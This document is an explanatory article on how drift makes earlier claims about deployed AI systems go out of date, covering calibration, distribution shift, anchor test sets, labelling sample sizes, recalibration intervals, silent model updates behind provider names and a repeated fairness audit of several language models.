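# Drift in deployed AI systems: how earlier claims about them go out of date, and how to make the corrections reviewable

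## What drift is and what it does to an earlier claim

People who deploy an AI system rely on claims about it, for example that it catches nine in ten of the cases it should, that its error rate is the same for two groups of applicants, or that a safety team found it fit for use. Each claim is made at a particular time, but the system, its users and the rules around it keep changing. Drift is a change after a claim is made, or a later discovery about the claim's basis, that makes the claim less true or less well supported. It can be slow, as when customers gradually change their writing style, or sudden, as when a provider replaces a model but keeps its name. Often nothing visibly fails. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), which deals with AI agents (systems that act through software tools over many steps), calls the result "evidence decay" and points out that a claim made on the day of release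 can go out of date while the system still passes every test it passed that day.

Take an invented case. An organisation receives 10,000 messages a month, and a few of them report real safety hazards. A model gives each message a score between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the message reports a real hazard, and sends every message scoring at least 0.20 to a person. The counts for January are these:

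| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazard | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No hazard | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Based on them, the organisation claims that the model catches 90% of hazards (180 of 200) and that 27% of the messages it flags concern real hazards (180 of 670).

### The parts of a claim

"It catches 90%" is shorthand. Written out, the claim has six parts:

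- the system version, meaning the model and everything configured around it, here including the threshold of 0.20;
- the measuring method, or how somebody arrived at the 180 and the 200;
- the environment, which is the messages that came in during January from the people who were then writing;
- the standard for a real hazard, both in the written rules and in the way reviewers read those rules;
- the assumptions that the figure needs in order to mean anything;
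- the date.

A system's version includes more than the model's name. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, treats the object of a claim as a "configured system", meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting. Published research often omits even the model's exact identity. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) reviewed 40 empirical papers and reports from the preceding year. Only seven gave a dated identifier or something comparably precise, and 35 included a model family that already had a public successor on the day the work appeared. Iacono chose the 40 for variety, so the counts do not give a rate for the field.

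*Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026), which argues that evaluation scores go out of date, cites work in which trivial formatting changes, such as reordering the answer choices or adjusting the white space, moved a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more. Someone who repeats a test with a slightly different prompt may therefore get a different score even if the system hasn't changed.

People write down a claim's assumptions less often than its other parts. One assumption behind the 90% figure is that the count of 200 is complete. If a message about a loose railing scored 0.05 and nobody read it, it is in neither the 180 nor the 200, and the true catch rate is below 90%.

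Without the date of a result, readers can't ask what has changed since. Iacono makes this point through grammar. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" reports an observation of one OpenAI model and stays true, while "Large language models achieve 68%" turns the same result into a present-tense statement about a population that keeps changing.

### Four kinds of drift

The four kinds of drift correspond to four of these parts. Calibration ageing is a change in what a reading means. For example, a score of 0.20 that used to mean a hazard one time in five might now mean one in nine. Environment shift is a change in the cases a system meets, or in how those cases relate to outcomes. Norm change is a change in the standard, whether someone rewrites the rules or the people who apply them come to judge differently. A false assumption is a premise of the claim that was never true or has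 stopped being true.

A new version of the system is not a separate kind of drift. It falls under false assumption, because the system in use is no longer the one somebody tested. It often brings calibration ageing too, since a probability of 0.20 from the new model need not mean what it did from the old one. Other people divide the subject differently (the UK's medical regulator has its own classification), and any division will leave some overlap. Here, the overlap is mostly between calibration ageing and the other kinds. A model's probabilities can become wrong because hazards have become rarer or because the safety team has redefined "hazard", and in both cases an analyst sees the outdated probability before the change that caused it.

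### Two senses of calibration

In machine learning, calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed event frequencies. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) credits this definition to the statistician Philip Dawid. In everyday terms, Lane (2025) asks in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* whether a model that puts 80% on an outcome is correct 80% of the time. In the message example, about one in five messages that score close to 0.20 should report a real hazard.

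A weaker requirement is that the average score over all 10,000 messages should match the overall frequency of hazards, which was 2% in January. A model can meet this requirement even if its high scores are much too high and its low scores are much too low.

Calibration is also separate from discrimination, the ability to rank real cases above the others. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022) note in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* that the standard curve for measuring discrimination depends only on the ranks of the predictions, so it carries no information about calibration. If every score in the example fell by half, the ranking would stay the same, but fewer messages would reach the fixed threshold and be sent to a person.

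The other sense comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines calibration as a two-step operation. The first step establishes a relation between known values, supplied by measurement standards, and the instrument's indications, including the uncertainties of both. The second uses that relation to turn an indication into a measurement result. If a thermometer reads 101 degrees in water known to be at 100, calibration consists of establishing the one-degree difference and then allowing for it, without adjusting the thermometer.

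Adjusting a thermometer is different from calibrating it. JCGM defines *adjustment of a measuring system* as what someone does to an instrument so that it gives prescribed readings, and warns against confusing this with calibration. Calibration has to come first, and the instrument usually needs calibrating again afterwards. Keeping the two separate is useful because a comparison made before the adjustment shows how far off the instrument was, and a technician can often use that figure to correct earlier readings. If the technician adjusts the instrument first, its later readings may be right, but nobody can work out how wrong the earlier ones were.

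Both senses apply to AI systems. The message model's scores are probabilities, and an automated judge (a model that scores another system's outputs) is a measuring instrument whose scores represent quality. Recalibrating either model means making a new mapping from its scores to what they mean, without retraining it; retraining is closer to adjustment.

JCGM's term *instrumental drift* covers only changes in readings that come from the instrument's own properties, not changes in the quantity being measured. By that usage, a judge drifts when its provider updates it, but a changing stream of messages is not drift. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) list, among the lessons of an AI workshop the previous November, the need for terminology that both the metrology and AI communities recognise.

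### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians describe changes in data with a few symbols. Let X be the input (a message) and Y the outcome (whether it reports a real hazard). P(X) is the input distribution, which describes what sorts of messages arrive and how often. P(Y) is the outcome frequency, which was 2% in January. P(Y|X) is the probability that a message with given content reports a real hazard. P(X|Y) describes what messages look like when they report a real hazard, or when they do not. Three terms build on these symbols. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) traces the terms to a taxonomy that Moreno-Torres and colleagues published in 2012.

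- Covariate shift is a change in P(X). A new site starts sending messages, so more of them concern vehicles. In the strict definition P(Y|X) stays fixed: a message with given wording is as likely to report a real hazard as before.
- Label shift, or prior-probability shift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines it. Hazards become rarer, but reports of them read as they always did.
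- Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), in the strict definition with P(X) fixed. The same messages arrive, but a given wording now goes with a real hazard more often, or less often.

Wan and colleagues drop the conditions about what stays fixed because, in practice, several shifts can occur together. One of their examples supports this. A model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, developed on patients in secondary care, showed lower sensitivity and specificity in primary care, where the condition is less common. They classify this as prior-probability shift, but a change in how common the condition is would not by itself change sensitivity, which is the proportion of people with the condition whom the model detects. Something else must also have differed between the two groups of patients.

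The strict definitions are still useful because they show which shifts input monitoring can and cannot detect. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested this by injecting artificial shifts into datasets for TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data. Label shifts barely changed the model's accuracy, but the input detector flagged them whenever they altered the input distribution, P(X). Concept shifts severely reduced accuracy, but the detector stayed at the same level as with no shift.

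None of the three terms identifies a cause. Wan and colleagues point out that several mechanisms can produce the same pattern in the data, and a change in P(Y|X) is the clearest case. It can happen because the world changed, as in their example of Covid-19, where vaccination and new variants altered how symptoms and scans related to the severity of the disease. It can also happen because somebody redefined Y. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for characterising shifts, gives the example of sepsis prediction when the label changes from the SIRS criteria, which are based on signs of inflammation, to SOFA, which scores organ failure. Some of the same patients then get a different label.

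*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) names shifts after their causes. Annotation shift, which corresponds roughly to concept shift in the general literature, is a difference in labelling policy or in the annotators' experience, such as when one hospital uses senior radiologists and another uses trainees. A reviewer needs to know whether the world has changed or only the definition. If the world has changed, the model is now wrong about hazards, but if only the definition has changed, it may be as good as ever at the task it was built for. The data alone can't show which happened, so someone has to find out whether the labelling rules, or the people applying them, have changed.

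Label shift shows how an environment shift leads to calibration ageing. Suppose hazards become half as common, at 100 a month, and everything else about the messages stays the same. The model still catches 90% of the hazards (90 messages) and still flags 5% of the other 9,900 messages (495). Of the 585 flagged messages, 90 are real hazards, or 15%. The first January claim still holds but the second does not, even though the model has not changed.

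The model's scores are also out of date. If the model was well calibrated in January, a score of 0.20 meant odds of 1 to 4 that the hazard was real. Halving the frequency of hazards roughly halves those odds, to 1 to 8, so the same score now goes with a real hazard about 11% of the time. P(Y|X) has therefore changed too, which is why the definition of label shift holds P(X|Y) fixed instead. In medicine, *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* notes that differences in how common a disease is can upset a model's calibration in particular. It adds that these differences arise because the disease's causes are more common at some sites than at others. Similarly, if hazards fell because the organisation repaired its staircases, reports about staircases would disappear while the others continued, so P(X|Y) would change too.

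### Drift and random variation

Figures also vary by chance when nothing has changed. The 90% is based on 200 hazards, which gives it a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, so January's data are compatible with a true catch rate from roughly 85% to 93%. Between two months with 200 hazards each, a gap of up to about six points is unremarkable. A month with 172 caught (86%) is therefore no evidence of drift, while a drop to 160 (80%) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. These calculations assume the messages are independent. If ten people write in about the same broken step, the real spread is wider.

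Under Wan and colleagues' definition, a difference between datasets counts as a shift only if it is systematic and not caused by sampling variability. To illustrate, they simulated 1,000 test datasets from the same source as the training data, so any spread in the measured error came only from sampling.

It is just as easy to miss a real change. With a sample this small, a real fall from 90% to 87% would go unnoticed in most single months, so an unremarkable result is weak evidence that the system is unchanged. Chance hardly matters when a claim rested on a premise that was never true, because more cases would not have corrected the premise.

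### Four effects on the claim

A person relying on the claim needs to know both what changed and what state the claim is now in.

Sometimes drift makes the number itself wrong. People have started reporting hazards as photographs with a two-word caption, and the model now catches 160 of 200, or 80%. The earlier figure of 90% is no longer true, and anyone who plans around it needs a new measurement.

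A number can also be correct by a standard that has since changed. If the safety team decides to count near misses as hazards, January's 180 of 200 remains correct under January's definition, but it can't be compared with a figure that uses the new definition until someone re-scores one set of messages under the other definition. Similarly, when an automated judge becomes stricter, its old scores are still accurate by the old standard but can't be compared directly with new ones.

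A claim can also expire on a known date. Suppose the provider replaced the model on the first of the month and nobody has measured it since. The 90% still stands for the period before the change, but there is no evidence for or against it afterwards. Gilda and Gilda propose that an expired score should drop to a floor meaning "uncertain, not disproved", which seems right. Iacono takes much the same view, that the old result is still evidence about the system somebody tested, but people can generalise less from it.

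Finally, the claim may never have had support. Reviewers may have read only flagged messages, and someone may have guessed the figure of 20 missed hazards. The true rate could still be 90%, but nobody had grounds for saying so, even in January. Unlike an expiry, this calls into question every decision that relied on the figure, from the first day on.

One event can affect different claims differently, as the halving of hazards did with the 90% and the 27%, so each claim needs its own verdict. Srivastava proposes a way to reach such verdicts in advance. Each piece of evidence has a list of the components it depends on and how critical each one is, and a change to a component leads to one of four results: no effect, a review by a person, a retest, or invalidity. If the evidence depends critically on the model, a patch to the model requires a review, a minor update requires a retest, and a major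 change invalidates the evidence. If the dependence is peripheral, even a major change requires at most a review. Srivastava offers these defaults as illustrations and says that nobody has yet validated the scheme. Even so, its rule for evidence with no listed dependencies is sensible. Any change larger than a patch requires a retest, because nobody can show that the change left the evidence unaffected.

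## Recording the claim and setting up fixed reference items

Srivastava's scheme for judging evidence after a change works only if somebody has listed beforehand what the evidence depends on. Measuring drift takes similar preparation. To show that a catch rate has fallen, an analyst needs the old rate, the cases it was calculated from and the counting method. These are hard to reconstruct a year later, when the provider may have withdrawn the model and the reviewers may have forgotten how they treated borderline messages.

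There is no agreed way of keeping such a record. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, surveyed the state of practice for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the results in March as NIST AI 800-4. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. They put the total attendance at over 250, although the figures they list for the three workshops add up to 216. From this material they derived six categories of monitoring:

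- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended;
- operations, or whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure;
- human factors, which covers how people interact with the system and the quality of what they get from it;
- security against attacks and misuse;
- compliance with laws, standards and guidelines;
- large-scale impacts on people and society.

Drift falls mainly under functionality. In that category, Rao and colleagues list detecting drift and the lack of good reference labels as barriers, and setting baselines and thresholds as a gap. Workshop participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and whether anyone had established a baseline. Some drift belongs in other categories. A changed regulation falls under compliance, and a change in how people use the outputs falls under human factors. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani,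 Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) has since adopted the six categories as targets for audits. NIST AI 800-4 collects difficulties and open questions and does not recommend methods. Two of its workshops were by invitation only, so it can't show how common each difficulty is.

### What to save before deployment

For the message model, a usable record would contain at least the following:

| What to save | Entry in the example | What it makes possible later |
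|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Model identifier, date, text processing, threshold of 0.20 | Telling a changed system from changed messages |
| Raw outputs | The score of every message | Recomputing January's figures at another threshold |
| Scoring rule | A hazard counts as caught if it scores at least 0.20 | Counting in the same way again |
| Labelled sample | The messages, each reviewer's label, the written definition of a hazard, and the way of choosing the messages | Re-labelling the same messages under a new definition |
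| Tolerance | Investigate if the catch rate falls to 80%; only the head of safety may change this limit | Judging a result by a limit that predates it |

A list of assumptions belongs in the same file, and so do any later corrections.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the provider, model, version and date, as well as the numerical precision, batch settings and hardware. In one of its experiments, six models chose repeatedly between the same two business plans. Two OpenAI models agreed with each other 90% of the time, but two Anthropic models agreed only 35% of the time. The experiment shows that a successor from the same provider can reverse an answer, but the percentages won't carry over to other tasks because it used a single pair of plans and models that have since been superseded.

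The scoring rule can matter just as much. Camuffo and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the same statement in three response formats. The model almost always answered "No" to a yes-or-no question, but leaned towards agreement when it answered on a five-point scale or with a probability. Someone who repeats a measurement in a different format may find a change that comes only from the format.

Raw outputs are cheap to store, and an organisation that keeps only the flags can't work out what a threshold of 0.15 would have flagged in January. Storing the messages needs more care because they may contain personal information, and Rao and colleagues list privacy among the barriers to monitoring. The organisation should settle at the start how long it may keep the messages, because a sample it must delete after six months can't be used for a comparison after a year.

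The tolerance should be set before any monitoring result arrives. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system in which a language model labels content so that a platform can estimate how much of it breaks the platform's rules. The team launches a measurement only if the model's labels agree with human labels within limits specific to the policy being measured.

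Someone also needs the authority to change the limit. NIST's *Good Measurement Practice for Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals* (2019), written for weights-and-measures laboratories, lets a laboratory's technical manager change the time between calibrations, but only with adequate data and a documented analysis. Lack of funding and the loss of competent staff are not adequate reasons. A similar rule would work well here. The head of safety could change the 80% limit with a dated explanation, but the team running the model couldn't relax it after a bad month.

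### Building a set of anchor items

The saved results show how the system performed in January. To find out whether it has changed since, someone has to run it on the same cases again. Anchor items serve this purpose. *Who Drifted* (2026) defines an anchor set as a fixed, held-out collection of items with frozen human labels. The evaluator draws it before monitoring starts and never uses it for calibration. In that paper, the set helps distinguish changes in an automated judge from changes in the system it scores, but the same reasoning applies to the message model. New kinds of message can't affect a fixed set, so if the model's scores on the set move by more than ordinary variation, something in the model or its configuration has changed. For the same reason, anchor items can't show whether the incoming messages have changed.

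*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run after every change. They should include typical examples of each main use and adversarial inputs aimed at known failures. For the message model, the team might choose 100 hazards and 100 harmless messages. Some should score close to 0.20, because a small change in the model will change the results for those first. Others should be obvious, because a failure on them would be serious.

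Hazards make up half of this set but 2% of real messages, and difficult cases are over-represented. The catch rate on the anchors is therefore not an estimate of the catch rate in use. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gives the same caveat about its own test suites.

Labelling is often harder than choosing the cases. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for unsafe behaviour. One developer, who worked on mental health, needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of annotation because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. Some developers saw such disagreement as an obstacle to overcome, and others saw it as a genuine difference of opinion about safety. Either way, it makes sense to keep each reviewer's label and reasons as well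 as the final decision.

Some disputed cases are also worth keeping. Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks, 94% of which disclosed uncertainty about their labels, often excluding borderline items by requiring a minimum level of agreement. Excluding these items makes the labels more reliable, but a set without them gives little warning when the standard shifts, because people will probably still agree about the obvious ones.

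The number of reviewers per item is part of the measuring method. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* found that even a majority vote of three people differs measurably from a single review. A team that switches from three reviewers to one to save money may see a change in its results that is unrelated to the model.

Keeping reference labels frozen is awkward because some will turn out to be wrong. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) treats a disagreement between a judge and a human rater as a possible label error, guideline ambiguity or judge error. It recommends versioning the labels and auditing them again. The safest way to do this is to keep the old label, add the new one with a date, and report results under both. Overwriting the old label can change the system's result on the reference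 items even when the system itself has not changed.

### Keeping anchors out of training and replacing them

An anchor item stops being useful once the system has learned it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which gives recommendations for language-model benchmarks, warns that contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith. A model may memorise a test item, part of its answer or closely related material. Even if the model never trains on the test, developers can overfit to it by keeping the changes that raise the model's score.

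The second route is probably more likely for a small organisation. If the team edits a prompt each time an anchor item fails, the anchors have become tuning data. The team needs a separate set for development, and should exclude the anchors and any near-copies from retraining data. One sign of a leak is that results improve on the anchors but not on newly labelled messages.

Anchors also go out of date. A set built in January may contain no photographs, even though many people are reporting hazards with photographs by autumn. Li and colleagues note that the field has no established norms for when to retire or revise a benchmark, and no equivalent of the deprecation notices used for software libraries. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* uses a static set to test new releases of the judge and a second set, renewed with newly resolved cases,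 to test the human raters. A similar division would suit the message model, with the static set used to check whether the model has changed and the renewed set used to check how well it handles current messages.

When replacing a set of reference items, the team should run the old and new items on the same version of the system. Suppose that version catches 90 of the 100 old hazards and 85 of the 100 new ones. The gap comes from the items and some random variation, so analysts should compare later results on the new set with 85. Without running both sets, they might mistake the five-point gap for a decline in the system's performance.

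### Measuring ordinary variation on the first day

Some models give different outputs for the same input. Camuffo and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same request 100 times, and its probability of choosing one of two business plans ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. The range persisted when they set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero. They attribute this to hardware and to rounding in the calculations. If the message model varied by only a tenth as much, a hazard that scored 0.21 in one run could score 0.19 in the next and go unflagged.

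A single run on the first day can't show how large this variation is. Suppose the team runs the 100 anchor hazards 19 times that day, and the model catches between 88 and 92 of them each time. If nothing changes, each of 20 runs is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance that the twentieth falls below 88 is at most one in 20. With only five first-day runs, the chance that the next run falls below their lowest result would be as high as one in six. This calculation assumes that the runs are comparable, so the team should spread them over the day. Runs within the same minute may share the same hardware and make the system look more consistent than it is.

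This variation is separate from the standard error of 2.1 percentage points on January's catch rate, which comes from chance in which hazards arrived. The anchors stay the same, so they aren't subject to that source of chance. A fall to 84 of 100 on the anchors would therefore be a clear sign of change, while the same fall among 100 newly arrived hazards would not.

### How many messages to label

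Since the claim is about real messages, checking the 90% also requires new labels. The number depends on the size of fall that matters. Suppose the organisation wants to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 90%, counting apparent rises as well as falls (a two-sided test). If the true rate has fallen to 80%, it wants an 80% chance of noticing, which statisticians call 80% power. The usual approximation for the number of hazards is:

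n = (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 86

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the false-alarm rate and the power. The square roots measure how much individual results vary at the old and new rates.

Only real hazards count towards the 86. If they make up 2% of messages, the team would need to label about 4,300 randomly drawn messages to find 86 on average, and about 5,100 for a 95% chance of finding at least 86.

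The formula also treats January's 90% as exact. That figure came from 200 hazards, and allowing for its sampling error raises the requirement to about 200 new hazards, or a full month of messages. Smaller falls take many more hazards to detect. A fall to 87% requires about 843, or more than four months of messages, even if the 90% is treated as exact.

### Targeted sampling and its bias

Rao and colleagues quote a paper that describes labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Labeling only the messages most likely to be hazards would reduce the work, but the sample would contain no information about the hazards the model missed. In January, reading the 670 flagged messages would have turned up 180 hazards, all of which the model had already caught.

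A better design has reviewers read some unflagged messages too. Suppose 150 of January's unflagged messages scored between 0.05 and 0.20 and contained 15 of the 20 missed hazards, while the other 9,180 scored lower and contained five. Reviewers could read all the flagged messages, all 150 in the middle group and a random tenth of the rest, for a total of 1,738 messages instead of 10,000. Each hazard they find in the lowest group then counts as ten, because they read only a tenth of that group.

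This weighting removes the bias but makes the estimate less stable. If the reviewers find no hazards in the lowest group, the estimated catch rate is 180 of 195, or 92%. Finding one hazard there lowers it to 88%, and finding two lowers it to 84%.

Leaving out the lowest group would make the estimate steadier but could hide the change the team is looking for. In the earlier example of hazards reported as photographs, the catch rate fell to 80% (160 of 200). If all 20 additional misses scored below 0.05, reviewers who skipped that group would find 160 caught hazards and 15 missed ones, and estimate the rate at 91%. Targeted sampling is reasonable only if every message has a known chance of selection, and the team should record those chances with the sample.

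### Checks at fixed intervals and after events

Rao and colleagues list the timing of checks as an open question. Participants in their workshops asked how often to check and whether time or events should determine this, "maybe both". Metrologists have long combined the two. NIST's *Good Laboratory Practice for Periodic Recalibration of State Standards* (2019) lets US state laboratories recalibrate when control charts or comparisons with other laboratories suggest a problem, but it also requires them to specify a maximum number of years and does not accept a policy of "calibration as needed". The same rule suits AI systems because an event can trigger a check only if somebody learns of it, and a provider may change a model without announcing it.

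*Directrices para la determinación de intervalos de recalibración de instrumentos de medición* (2022) is joint guidance from ILAC and OIML, the international bodies for laboratory accreditation and legal metrology. It bases the first recalibration interval on a risk assessment, with factors including the accuracy required, how heavily people use the instrument and its tendency to drift. It recommends checking new equipment more often and advises against fixed intervals unless a standard or specified method requires them.

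One of its methods for revising an interval is the "staircase", in which a good result lengthens the next interval and a bad one shortens it. ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), the edition it replaced, gives the example of lengthening the interval if the error is within 80% of the permitted maximum. This rule needs care when the result comes from a sample. If the tolerance is ten points, the limit for lengthening is eight, and a catch rate of 83% meets it because it is seven points below January's. But if that rate is based on 86 hazards, the true rate could be as low as about 75%, and lengthening the interval would be a mistake.

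The staircase also relies on past stability being a guide to the future. That is reasonable for a steel weight, which wears slowly, but a served model can be stable for a year and change overnight. The method that ILAC and OIML call "black-box" testing is a closer match. A few critical properties are checked quickly and often, and the instrument gets a full calibration if it fails. ILAC and OIML rate the method high for reliability and low for effort, but they warn of two weaknesses that anchor items share: the instrument may be failing on a property the check doesn't measure, and the checking device may drift too.

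For the message model, the team could run the anchors every week and after every known change to the model, prompt or threshold. With a one-in-20 false-alarm rate, weekly runs will produce two or three false alarms a year, so the team should repeat a bad run before investigating. It could also label 1,000 random messages a month, which would yield 86 hazards in a little over four months. If the definition of a hazard changes or a new site joins, it could label a larger sample immediately.

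Longer intervals between checks save labelling but increase the work when something has gone wrong. ILAC and OIML warn that a very long interval can force a laboratory to withdraw many results or repeat a lot of work. If the organisation checks the catch rate every six months and finds a fall, it may have to reconsider up to 60,000 messages.

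## Checking that the system in use is the one that was tested

The 90% catch rate in January was measured on one model in one configuration. If the organisation ran the message model on its own computers, it could compare the model's files with a saved copy. With a served model, it sends each message to a model name and gets a score back, and the provider decides which model runs under that name. If the catch rate falls, an investigator should first rule out a change in the system, because blaming the messages or the reviewers assumes that the model stayed the same.

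### How a model changes behind its name

An alias points to whichever version of a model the provider currently recommends, while a snapshot name, often with a date in it, should always point to the same version. The alias deepseek-chat has worked continuously since May 2024, and in that time DeepSeek has pointed it to several models in turn. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offered versioned names, but only two published a central list of the snapshots behind their aliases. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering requests was the one in its safety evaluation.

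A model name without a date isn't necessarily an alias. Abraham and Bucknall give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias, but according to *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Anthropic documents the undated names of that generation of Claude models as fixed snapshots.

A snapshot fixes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but the provider can still change the hardware, software and settings used to run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure faults from August and September 2025. In one, the company sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to load balancing. Another fault put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the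 decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Default settings and standing instructions can also differ between the system tested and the one in use. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a decline in the quality of the company's programming tool in March and April 2026. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm from the instruction, but when the company later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. None of these changes affected the API, the interface through which other programs call the model, so a customer who used the tool but tested the model through the API would have found nothing wrong.

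A service sometimes answers with a different model from the one requested. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 access points run by "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and 11 of the access points failed a check of the model's identity. Official providers also redirect requests from one model to another. Facchini's *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) records that Google sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash from 8 October 2026. Facchini uses "product drift" for the replacement or retirement of models, and "version drift" for changes in how a provider serves the same model.

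### The 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions

Much of the early concern about such changes came from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose. Random variation can't explain a fall of that size. When Chen and colleagues asked the same version the same questions twice, its answers differed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

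The fall is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues attribute part of it to GPT-4 becoming less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. Critics also objected that some of the measured changes were changes in format. In the programming task, the June models often wrapped their code in formatting marks for display on a web page. The test ran each answer unaltered, so correct code could fail. Such a change can break a customer's software, but it doesn't show that the model has become worse at programming. The message model could cause the same problem if it began to return "0.20 (low)" when the organisation's software expected only a number. The saved raw outputs would show this change at once.

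The comparison also provides little evidence about fixed names, because the two versions were openly different. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a closer case, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one API name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. However, the provider could point that name at updated versions.

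### Facchini's repeated audit

Facchini asked whether a fairness audit, a check for differences in how a system treats groups of people, still describes a model a year later. Each model played a venture capitalist who read a short pitch for a language-learning tool and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name and university varied to signal gender, one of six origins, and either an elite education (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged each of the 216 resulting founder profiles 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per run.

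The three waves, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, included 248,400 calls in total. The last wave accounts for 194,400 of them because six models each judged six pitches. The table shows what happened to the four models in the first wave and how large the education premium was. The premium is measured as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

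| Model in the first wave | What happened to it | Premium, Sept 2025 | Successor | Successor's premium, Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 (OpenAI) | Still available; shutdown due January 2027 | 0.47 | gpt-5.6-sol | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| gemini-2.0-flash (Google) | Google shut it down in June 2026 | 0.42 | gemini-3.7-flash | 0.41 | 0.61 (gemini-3.8-flash) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Its host, Together AI, withdrew it from the access route in May 2026 | 0.24 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.77 | 0.84 |
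| mistral-large-2411 | Mistral retired it in May 2026 | 0.23 | mistral-large-2512 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Only gpt-4.1 was still available under its dated name after a year. Its education premium had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37, or from about €17,000 to €13,000 per founder. Facchini tested this together with eight other effects of gender, origin and university country. If nothing had changed, differences this large across the nine effects would arise about once in 200 times (p = 0.005). The prompts were byte-identical, so a change in wording can't have caused the differences.

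It is much less certain which effects changed. If every call counts as independent, the fall in the education premium is significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.029). But the calls use only 36 founder names, and a model's output may depend on the particular name. In a stricter test that treats each name as the unit, the p-value is 0.084 before correction and 0.585 after. None of the nine effects is individually significant in this test.

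The logs from the first wave also omit the model version that OpenAI reported with each answer. The only evidence that the answers came from gpt-4.1 is the code that sent the requests, because OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. Even with a complete log, outputs alone can't show whether OpenAI changed its infrastructure or replaced the model.

Facchini repeated the audit after five weeks to see how much a model varies over a short period. The premium of gpt-4.1 was 0.38, almost the same as the 0.37 in September, which suggests that the change over the year was more than ordinary variation. Other models were less steady. The premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a change that passed the stricter test. That of gpt-5.6-sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, a change that did not pass. It had also moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run,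 a larger change than gpt-4.1's over a year. A single repeat is too little to establish how much gpt-4.1 varies from day to day, so the p-value of 0.005 is good evidence that its premium differed between two days a year apart, but weaker evidence of a lasting change.

All four successors differed from their predecessors in the overall pattern of effects. In three of the pairs, the two models were measured a year apart, so the differences could also reflect anything else that changed in that time. Only the two OpenAI models were run on the same day, and the difference in their education premium was no longer statistically significant after correction.

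An auditor who looked only at the amounts founders received would have reported that DeepSeek's successor was less biased. Among founders who received money, the gap between elite and other founders shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000. But the gap in the share who received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points.

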